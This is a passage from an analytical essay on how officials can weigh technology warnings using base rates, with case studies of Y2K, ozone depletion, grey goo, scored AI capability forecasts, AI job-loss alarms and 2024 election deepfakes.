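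David Gerard, a cryptocurrency critic who has often seen its promoters use the chart to explain away failure, quotes Mullany's explanation for the chart's popularity. People remember successful technologies because they see them everywhere, and forget the failed ones. They also remember their own predictions as better than they were. Gerard adds that smartphones appeared on the 2006 chart already recovering from a disappointment, though they had never been at the peak.

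In 2024 The Economist traced breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation to excitement to disappointment to widespread adoption. It also estimated that six in ten of those that reached the disappointment stage did not recover.

If both figures describe the same set of technologies, they can be combined. A fifth of all the technologies completed the cycle, and they made up 40% of those that slumped, so about half must have slumped. Of every 100 technologies, then, about 20 slumped and recovered, 30 slumped without recovering, and 50 never slumped, either because they spread steadily or because they never got far enough to disappoint anyone.

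Not every count agrees. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a 2020 study of 151 emerging technologies in which most went through all five stages of Gartner's curve. I expect such counts to differ, because there is no agreed way to measure "expectations" and analysts may interpret the same setback differently. *Modeling Hype*, which simulates how media attention and expectations feed on each other, also describes the evidence as mixed. In its early simulations, expectations overshoot much as they do in Gartner's curve. That would explain the rise and fall in excitement, but the pattern is a poor guide to whether a particular product will be worth buying.

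Suppose a supplier tells a chief executive that a disappointing technology is only in its trough, and that any firm that hasn't adopted it will be out of business in five years. On The Economist's figures, the technology has a 40% chance of recovering. Suppose the executive also thinks that, if it does recover, a late adopter has a 25% chance of being ruined. (I made up the 25%, and a real firm would have to estimate it for its own market.) The chance of ruin from waiting is then 40% × 25%, or 10%. That may still justify a cheap trial, but it is far below the certainty the supplier claimed, and a firm that commits to the technology now has a 60% chance of being stuck with something that never recovers.

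By the same figures, many technologies become ordinary without any slump, so a firm that holds off on AI until a crash lowers prices may be waiting for something that never happens. Gartner does advise that it may be better to wait for others to deliver value if there are too many unanswered questions about a technology's commercial viability. Fenn meant the original chart partly as a warning to buyers, but she has also said that the serious threats to a company's survival probably come from moving too slowly.

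Decisions about AI are now mostly about particular uses. Gartner (2026) reports that investment in AI remains strong, firms get uneven value from it, and organisations are adopting AI agents faster. It thinks the defining question of the year is whether a firm can account for what its AI is doing and what it costs. An executive can answer that for one tool in one department without knowing where AI as a whole sits on any technology curve.

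### Which past warnings count as similar

An official using these counts still has to choose which past warnings to compare with the new one. More counting won't settle that choice, because every warning resembles many others in some way. This is the reference class problem, and with AI the choice makes an enormous difference to the answer.

A sceptic might group the AI Security Institute's letter to Burnham with the fears on Bilton's list. Laplace's rule, applied to ten false alarms and no true ones, then gives a prior of 1 in 12, or 8%, that the letter's warning is true. Someone else might group the letter with Mazur's public alarms, 58% of which were true.

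Mazur's finding about sources also leaves the question open. The Institute is part of the government, and warnings from officials did badly in his study, but it is also a research body that tests AI models, and warnings from scientific institutions did well. The table shows the result of treating the Institute as each kind of source. It uses the made-up split of Mazur's cases from above, then adds evidence with a likelihood ratio of four, as in the first section.

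| Reference class | Came true | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventions on Bilton's list | 0 of 10 | 8% | 27% |
| Health alarms from officials and campaigners (made-up split) | 5 of 15 | 33% | 67% |
| All of Mazur's health alarms | 18 of 31 | 58% | 85% |
| Health alarms from scientific institutions (made-up split) | 13 of 16 | 81% | 95% |

Two officials could agree completely about the evidence, make no arithmetic mistakes, and still arrive at 27% and 95%.

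None of these classes fits the letter well. Bilton picked his examples because they were false, and Mazur's cases are mostly about chemicals and medicines, which don't improve every few months. People can also dispute how each class is scored. Some count the year 2000 computer problem as a false alarm because little went wrong, while others count it as a successful warning because of the repairs.

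The obvious comparison for a warning of human extinction is earlier predictions of the end of the world. All of them failed, but that record is less informative than it looks, because nobody would have been left to record a success. Warnings of mass death short of extinction have sometimes been right, and Alexander gives the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as examples.

The most useful class would be much narrower, containing only warnings of catastrophe from a specific technology by people who understood it. That would exclude trains and coffee. It would include nuclear weapons, because in 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that a chain reaction could lead to extremely powerful bombs. Six years later the United States dropped two on Japan. The class would also include molecular nanotechnology. In about 2005, some people who studied it warned of arms races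 in tiny machines. They expected the technology to take about ten years to develop and wanted a single international body to control its development. The engineering turned out to be far harder than they had thought, and the machines still don't exist.

Those two cases give a base rate of 50%, which is almost meaningless because one more case would change it to 33% or 67%. A useful dataset would need to cover dozens of warnings and record who issued each one, whether people building the technology shared the fear, how well the argument held up against what was known at the time, what happened, and whether anyone acted on the warning.

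Nobody seems to have compiled a dataset comparing how often warnings from a technology's builders and from outsiders came true. It would be useful for judging warnings about AI, because many of them come from people who build it, including the heads of the largest companies. Earlier warnings often came from outsiders. For example, the people who feared that locomotives would asphyxiate passengers were generally not locomotive engineers. Builders' warnings are probably right more often than outsiders', but without a count an official can't be sure of that or tell how large the difference is.

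Until someone does the work, an official can try two or three reference classes that a sensible opponent would accept and see whether the choice changes the decision. If a precaution is worth taking even at an 8% chance that the warning comes true, officials don't need to settle whether the right figure is 58%. If it is worth taking only above 50%, the choice of class will probably decide the matter, and officials should say which class they used so that others can challenge it.

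## Separating false alarms from disasters that were prevented

Every base rate in the previous section depended on somebody marking past warnings as true or false. That is easy when the harm occurs. When it doesn't, either the warning was wrong or people heeded it and prevented the harm, and the outcome looks the same in both cases.

*What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?* (Arthur, 2000) illustrates the problem with a joke. Just before the year 1000, a German town hears that the new century will bring rats, so it hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the city fathers, feeling foolish, call the preventers in to explain themselves.

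Finding out whether preventers kept rats out of a town requires a comparison with towns that hired none. Suppose 100 towns hired preventers and 100 similar towns did not. If rats came to 30 of the towns without preventers and only 2 of the towns with them, the warning was true and the preventers averted about 28 infestations. If rats came to 2 towns in each group, the preventers achieved nothing. By this test, the American swine flu vaccinations of 1976 did not prevent an epidemic, because none occurred among the people who went unvaccinated.

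Comparing towns with and without rat preventers can mislead. The towns without them may have had no grain to attract rats, or may have quietly bought cats. Preventers in neighboring towns may also have killed the rats before they spread. All three complications arose with the Year 2000 computer bug.

### The year 2000 problem

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved scarce storage by writing years with two digits, so their software would read the year 2000 as 00 and often treat it as 1900. In January 2000, the payroll system at a Berlin opera house calculated that a child born in 1995 was 95 years old and denied the parents a family subsidy. The example comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had run a consultancy's international work on the problem.

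Thomas had a stake in showing that the work mattered, but many of his examples are test results that anyone could have checked before 2000 by setting a clock forward. When Chrysler did this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get in or out. When a Swedish nuclear utility tried it in 1998, the computers shut down the reactor. About 10% of the machines that read Visa cards could not handle a card expiring after 1999.

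Forecasts of the Y2K bug's effects varied widely. The US Department of Commerce expected no lasting effect on GDP, while some survivalists expected the end of civilisation. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A tech-linked world faces 'Y2K'*, the Gartner Group estimated that at least two-thirds of companies in Russia and China would suffer a "mission-critical failure", as would half of those in Japan and 15% in the United States.

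The most frightening forecasts concerned embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, power stations and pipelines. In early 1999 experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of the year, tests pointed to a rate of 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Repairs can't explain that drop. Thomas cites a British estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide, and 2% of those is 140 million, too many to replace in a few months. Most of the drop must have come from finding out that few chips depended on the year.

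Estimates of what the repairs cost worldwide ran from about $200 billion to $500 billion. The Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion. British central government spent £380 million, and ministers later called the result "an outstanding success" in a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2001).

The date passed quietly, but some systems failed. Wind-shear alarms at several airports were down for up to two hours, and a botched repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. The worst British failure went unnoticed for months. From January 2000, a laboratory system at nine hospitals miscalculated women's ages, so more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told they needed no further testing.

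The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been justified, but it did not compare costs with benefits, and its members had spent two years urging people to prepare. They based this conclusion on what they had known in 1998 and early 1999, when the threat looked too dire for a smaller effort. That is a fair defence of the decision, but it doesn't establish that the threat was real. In a CBS News poll, 63% of Americans credited the time and effort spent on repairs for the lack of problems, and 32% thought the problems had never been serious.

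### Countries and firms that did little

Among the countries slow to prepare for the year 2000 bug, critics mentioned Italy most. Its official year 2000 body first met in February 1999, and in November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Paraguay's year 2000 coordinator expected so many disruptions that the government would have to declare martial law. None of these countries suffered serious failures. A banker on an international year 2000 group admitted that her colleagues had expected "some significant blowouts", according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

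Italy had done more than its reputation suggested, though. Commentators quoted a government outlay of only £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* (2000) explains that this covered only the running costs of a coordination office and left out billions spent by departments and businesses. Thomas quotes figures for each country's 1999 spending per telephone line, using lines as a crude stand-in for computers. The United States spent about $195 a line and Italy $97, so comparing the two countries means comparing a lot of preparation with about half as much.

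Bulgaria is a better example of a country that did almost nothing. It spent $2 a line, against $318 in Sweden, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a body set up under the United Nations to coordinate repairs. The Center found no serious disruption of critical services in any country. But Bulgaria depended less on computers than Sweden did, so failures would have done less damage there.

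Small American firms make a cleaner test because they worked in the same economy as the giants that had prepared. According to *The challenge of Y2K* in The Christian Science Monitor, an October 1999 survey found that more than half of the small businesses at risk, as many as 1.5 million employers, planned to ignore the Y2K problem. The head of the president's year 2000 council feared that some would go out of business. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reported that the government's help centre for small firms took about 40 calls on 3 January, the first working day of the year, roughly as many as on the days before. Callers had corrupted spreadsheets, but none said they couldn't ship goods or pay staff.

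That is a very small number. If only 1% of those firms (15,000) had been crippled, and only 1% of the crippled firms had called for help, the centre would have had 150 extra calls.

Firms and governments did hide some failures. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had found many. The missing reports don't vindicate the gloomiest forecasts, though, because people can hide an embarrassing failure as small as a faulty cash register, but not a national blackout.

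### Was the money wasted?

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of it was. He had called the problem exaggerated in 1999, so he too was defending a record. His alternative was to repair the few systems that had to work continuously and let everyone else "fix on failure", which is how people deal with most computer bugs (Quiggin 2005, *The Y2K scare*).

Quiggin argues in part that the evidence was available before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and some were badly prepared. Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to happen in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No critical system was reported to have failed in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. This goes a little too far, because many of the systems that coped in 1999 had already been repaired. But the lack of reported critical failures that year was still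 evidence, and hardly anyone in charge changed course because of it.

Quiggin attributes this to managers' incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would get little thanks for saving money, and would be blamed, and perhaps sued, if something broke. Arguing for repairing everything carried almost no risk, because a January without failures would look like proof that the repairs had worked. Umpleby, who studied how organisations handled the problem, describes a British project manager who expected only small effects but didn't tell his superiors, because he needed their commitment to get the changes made.

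Defenders of the spending reply that early repairs also protected those who started late. Quiggin's *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, compares this effect to herd immunity. When a supplier corrected its software, every customer got the correction. Multinationals repaired systems abroad, and Motorola paid overtime for support that kept paging and radio networks running in Italy. Early starters also found out where the dangerous chips were, so late starters didn't have to search for them.

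Above all, repairs became much cheaper. In 1996 they cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and forecasters expected more than $4 by 1998 because programmers would be scarce. Instead, automated tools cut the cost to a few cents. A firm with 10 million lines would have paid $10 million to $20 million in 1996, but only about $300,000 at three cents a line. The lower cost let countries that had looked hopelessly late catch up in the last months of 1999.

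Quiggin answers that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, each needing its own check, other people's work could not have helped much. He is right, which is another reason to think the fears about embedded chips were wrong. He also asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, didn't copy Italy and wait for other people's tools. One country could have done so, but if every country had waited, nobody would have written the tools. Waiting also looked expensive in 1996, when people expected prices to rise.

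The comparison with Italy can therefore put a value only on the extra American effort. The United States spent about $98 more per line than Italy in 1999. Over 172 million lines, that comes to roughly $17 billion, half of all American spending on the problem that year. If the extra money bought nothing, the United States wasted $17 billion. The waste would be smaller if American systems were more tangled and harder to fix, as the Senate committee believed. The comparison can't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because no country was in that position.

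Quiggin found in 2005 that no government had seriously evaluated the programme afterwards, and twenty years later he thought hardly anyone had changed their mind. Splitting the warning into separate claims is more useful than arguing over it as a whole.

| Claim | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Important software would go wrong unless someone fixed it | Tests with clocks put forward, and failures where repairs were missed | True |
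| Embedded chips would fail in large numbers | Tests in late 1999 found almost none that would | False |
| Small firms that did nothing would be in serious trouble | Most had only minor glitches | Mostly false |
| Poorly prepared countries would suffer severe disruption | None did, but most had help or did late repairs | Unclear |

### A danger that everybody shared

In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) found it odd that the champions of the effort to fix the year 2000 computer bug included companies and governments that routinely opposed precautions against environmental dangers. The chemical industry had opposed the warning about the ozone layer in just that way.

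In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere. Sunlight there would break them apart and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss. Even so, the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them.

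America's National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone, but by 1984 it had cut this to between 2% and 4%. An official judging the warning that year could easily have dismissed it as exaggerated. In 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station had fallen by about a third. Molina and Rowland had been right that CFCs destroy ozone, but their calculations had left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which make the damage over Antarctica much worse.

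Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later amendments turned the cut into a ban.

Comparing countries that followed the ozone treaty with countries that ignored it can't show whether the treaty prevented a disaster, because all countries share the same ozone layer. The evidence has to come from the harm that did occur and from what followed the bans. In 1987 a research aircraft flew into the Antarctic ozone hole and found that ozone fell sharply just where a reactive form of chlorine rose. After the bans took effect, chlorine in the stratosphere peaked and began to decline, and the ozone layer has slowly started to recover.

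Scientists use simulations to estimate the harm that didn't arrive. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA and elsewhere modelled a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. By 2065, that world had lost two-thirds of its ozone, and ultraviolet light strong enough to burn skin had more than doubled in northern summers. The exact figures depend on the assumed growth, which might have slowed without a treaty. But the model's chemistry also has to reproduce the ozone losses that scientists measured, which gives these estimates a much firmer basis than any estimate of what would have happened if the year 2000 computer bug hadn't been fixed.

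### An alarm that nobody needed to act on

The engineer Eric Drexler introduced "grey goo" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined molecule-sized machines that could copy themselves from whatever lay around them, and warned that escaped ones might multiply until they had consumed all life on Earth. In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, raised the same fear in *Wired* and argued that researchers should give up some kinds of work altogether.

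Joy was a distinguished technologist, and the harm he described was as large as a harm can be. The British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine nanotechnology, and their 2004 review covered grey goo, the self-replicating machines Joy had warned about, in an annex. The reviewers had received no evidence that anybody would be able to build such a machine in the foreseeable future. It would have to find energy and raw materials and copy itself unaided. Only living things did this, and nobody knew how to make a mechanical device of any size that could do it. The reviewers wanted regulators to look instead at nanoparticles, tiny grains of ordinary materials that companies were already putting into products. Nobody had properly studied their effects on the lungs and the environment.

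They looked for a step the argument depended on and found that nobody could carry it out, rather than relying on a list of past panics. Molina and Rowland's argument had no such gap, because chemists could test in a laboratory whether sunlight of the right wavelength releases chlorine from CFCs.

Drexler himself softened his warning in the same year. In a paper with Chris Phoenix in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident. He told *Nature* he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". He still thought somebody might one day build such a machine deliberately, and he did not give up on molecular manufacturing.

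The warning about grey goo, or runaway self-replicating nanomachines, is easier to judge than the warning about the year 2000 problem. Governments took no special precautions against grey goo, so precautions can't explain why it hasn't happened. Anyone who expected the danger soon was wrong. Nobody has built such machines, so whether they would be dangerous remains untested.

### Keeping the record straight

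How an official classifies these cases changes the prior for the next warning. Take a made-up record of 20 old warnings. The harm occurred in 4 cases, and people prevented it in 6. The other 10 were false alarms, though officials had taken precautions against 5 of them. The correct base rate of real dangers is therefore 10 in 20. The table shows how two kinds of misclassification change this rate, and how new evidence with a likelihood ratio of four updates it.

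| How the official files quiet outcomes | Came true | Prior | After the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averted harms count as false alarms | 4 of 20 | 20% | 50% |
| Each case goes where it belongs | 10 of 20 | 50% | 80% |
| Every quiet outcome after a precaution counts as a success | 15 of 20 | 75% | 92% |

Counting averted harms as false alarms does the most damage in institutions that are good at preventing harm, because the more harms they avert, the less they believe the next warning. If officials had averted 9 of the 10 real dangers instead of 6, the same mistake would give a prior of 1 in 20, or 5%.

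Crediting every quiet outcome to precautions is the opposite mistake, because nothing can then count against a precaution once somebody has taken it. An official who also counted quiet outcomes where nobody had taken precautions as prevented disasters would judge 20 out of 20 warnings correct, a prior that no evidence could lower.

Some cases will stay unclear, and an official can record those as fractions. If there seems to be a 40% chance that a warning was true and people averted the harm, it can count as 0.4 of a true warning. The four claims in the year 2000 table might be scored 1, 0, 0.1 and 0.4, each with a quarter of the usual weight because they come from a single episode. The year 2000 problem would then count as about 0.4 of a true warning, and a colleague who disagrees can say which of the four scores is wrong.

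## Checking the record of forecasts and alarms about AI

An official judging a warning about AI could compare it with earlier predictions about AI rather than with warnings about trains, pesticides or the Y2K bug. The AI predictions are a narrower reference class, and researchers have already scored many of them. But they vary in what they predict. Some are about what the systems will be able to do, others are about their effects on jobs or elections, and some are alarms about a single model that a company was about to release. Recent forecasts of capability have mostly been too low, while the loudest alarms about social effects have mostly been exaggerated or premature, so a single base rate would be wrong for each kind.

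### What AI would be able to do

AI researchers promised too much in the field's first few decades. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) recounts that the organisers of a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had conjectured that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Funders lost patience in the 1970s, and again in the late 1980s when commercial systems disappointed their buyers. Anyone who lived through those slumps had good reason to doubt the next forecast.

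Since about 2021, the same doubts would usually have led an official astray. The clearest evidence comes from a tournament held between June and October 2022, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews. The Institute brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were superforecasters, meaning generalists with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. Four of those were about AI, and the table shows the probability that each group had given to what then happened. (The first three rows are standard tests of language models.)

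| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

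Both groups were surprised, the superforecasters more so. Together, the four outcomes probably favour the experts by a ratio much closer to the one in a single row, which is between 2 and 4, than to the 65 or so an official would get by multiplying all four. Multiplying would be right only if the outcomes were independent, and all of them depended on how quickly language models improved.

Across all 38 questions, though, the experts and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, against the superforecasters' 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts had also expected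 faster progress on AI than the superforecasters did, which made their AI forecasts less wrong.

Other contests ranked professional forecasters and AI experts differently, but the predictions were again too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, had professional forecasters predict AI scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and they guessed too low. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters also guessed too low in a follow-up contest for 2023, and that AI experts guessed even lower. Officials can't assume that either group is more accurate, but they can expect both to have underestimated progress.

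In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. They also failed to beat one that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't beat the trend algorithm.

### People who expected fast progress

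Many of the 2022 participants were not especially interested in AI. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked at 421 people who had answered a survey about what would happen in 2025, most of whom had found it through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Sceptics call people with such views alarmists, so the accuracy of their short-term forecasts matters.

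| Question | Level when they forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
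| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were about right on maths, too high on software bugs, and too low on hacking and revenue. The revenue forecast was too low partly because its starting figure was a few months old. But revenue grew almost fivefold from the correct starting point of about $6.4 billion, so a forecaster who started there and expected it to triple would still have been too low, at about $19 billion.

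Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chances that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for a rise from low to medium in cybersecurity, 65% for the same rise in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three rises happened. Many forecasters had wrongly thought it would be hard for a model to give a novice meaningful help with such weapons.

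Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd writes about advanced AI for a living and had argued in 2025 that it might come soon, so he had a reason to like this result. But he also published his own misses, including a forecast that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people's forecast, and AI had reached 94% by September.

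Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the old and the new. He had also misjudged how scores on hard tests rise. When progress is steady, a low score tends to multiply, so going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. If a model gains two points in a year, a forecast of two more points the next year will be far too low.

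The forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd, who had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, and the AI critic Gary Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy".

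### People who expected too much

Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than has occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes far more capable than people. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026 they had raised this estimate to about 75%. At that pace, a development the scenario expected in 12 months would take 16. It would be a bad mistake to treat a one-year prediction as failed because it is four months late.

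Chief executives' most confident statements have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous project, logs the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the Olympiad gold medal prediction had come true. The misses included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Hinton's remark about radiologists. Five is a small sample, and prominent predictions are probably bolder than average. Both sets of results fit Todd's rule of thumb that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, listeners should expect it in six to 18.

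Sceptics' forecasts can also be checked. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the predictions of Zitron, a prominent critic who said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22% in 2025 and by 30% in the first half of 2026.

An official who gets a capability forecast should therefore move it earlier if it comes from a general panel, and somewhat later if it comes from someone selling AI. The size of the adjustment depends on when the forecast was made, because forecasters learn. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the median date by which surveyed AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. Todd says his forecasts improved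 once he had corrected his two mistakes. An official who moves a forecast three years earlier when the forecaster has already done so would correct for the same error twice.

A test score is also much easier to check than to interpret. Companies train their models to do well on popular tests, and the questions sometimes leak into the training data. But Todd notes that by October 2026, AI had also solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. Nobody could have leaked the answers to those, so the underestimates can't all be due to bad tests.

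### Sixty years of alarms about jobs

Warnings that computers will abolish work are older than most of today's workers. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". It argued that computers and automatic machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour, so most people could no longer get their income from jobs and the government should guarantee everyone an income instead. American unemployment was then about 5%. By 1969 it had fallen to 3.5%, helped by spending on the Vietnam war, and the number of Americans in work has more than doubled since 1964.

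The best-known modern figure comes from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and other machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand according to whether computers could do them. They then trained a statistical model on descriptions of those occupations and used it to score 702 occupations. Those that scored above 70% counted as high risk.

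Readers often took the 47% as a forecast of unemployment, but Frey and Osborne had said that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear. They asked which jobs computers could technically do, and left out wages, regulation and whether customers would accept the change. In 2016 researchers working for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks individual workers said they did, instead of giving everyone in an occupation the same score. They put the share of jobs at high risk at 9%, because many people in "high risk" occupations also spend time persuading, teaching or dealing with colleagues, which computers were then bad at. By 2024 the United States had over 15 million more people in work than in 2013.

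"The Future of Employment" estimated in 2013 that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation. If this was a forecast of job losses within a decade, it failed, but if it was a claim about what machines could do, it might still turn out to be too low. An official who records it as a false alarm should specify which claim was false.

### What happened to jobs after ChatGPT

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, looked for early signs of such losses in the monthly records of millions of workers held by ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs that AI can do a lot of, such as programming and customer service, with workers of the same age in other jobs. After allowing for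 changes that affected a whole firm, employment of the young workers in exposed jobs had fallen by 16% relative to the others. Older workers in the same jobs were unaffected.

In August 2026 the three economists extended the data to June, as 冷眸 (2026) describes in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* on the Chinese business site Huxiu. On a slightly different measure, the gap had grown from 15% to 19% in a year, mostly because firms were hiring fewer beginners, not dismissing them. But the gap shrinks after adjustment for education, part of it began before generative AI was widespread, and it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys. The economists present it as a pattern, not as proof that AI caused it.

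In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu tested a narrower worry, raised by Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, that 2026's graduates could face their highest unemployment rate in years. They used the official American household survey for June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but it still showed no significant rise in 2026.

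A third approach is to ask workers. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist who calls himself an AI pessimist, had YouGov survey 1,250 American workers that summer. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had been promoted because of it, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). If the 3% holds for all 160 million or so American workers, about 5 million people lost a job to AI over three and a half years. American employers dismiss about 20 million people in an ordinary year, so AI would account for roughly one dismissal in 14. However, workers may not know why they lost a job, and the survey leaves out jobs that firms never advertised.

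These results are more compatible than they seem. Suppose 30% of graduates would normally go into the most exposed jobs, and firms now hire 19% fewer of them. That affects 5.7% of all graduates. If four in five of those find other work, graduate unemployment rises by only about 1.1 points, which a survey could easily miss. The graduates who found other work would show up in the payroll data but not in the unemployment rate. (All of these figures except the 19% are hypothetical, and the 19% may not be entirely due to AI.)

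On the evidence so far, the general alarm about jobs is wrong or early, but a smaller alarm about young people looks plausible. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the three Stanford economists, said in August that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction" (Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026)). Lorica (2026), in *AI and the Job Market*, concludes from the data that AI is changing work faster than it is changing employment. Amodei's prediction runs until May 2030, so nobody can score it yet. Most forecasters on Todd's panel expected GDP and employment to have barely moved by now, so careful numerical forecasts about jobs have been much more accurate than speeches.

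### The election deepfakes of 2024

Another alarm can now be checked because it was about elections in 2024. More than 60 countries held national elections that year, and many people feared that deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI, would swamp them. In January the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because of AI. A few days later thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a copy of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary.

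Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation its fact-checkers had rated, though Meta had an interest in a low number because it hosted the content. Kapoor and Narayanan, who had objected to putting probabilities on human extinction from AI, examined all 78 election deepfakes in a database kept by the magazine *Wired*. Half were not meant to deceive, and some politicians had used AI openly. They judged that the makers of the deceptive ones could have produced something similar cheaply without AI, by hiring an actor or editing a real clip.

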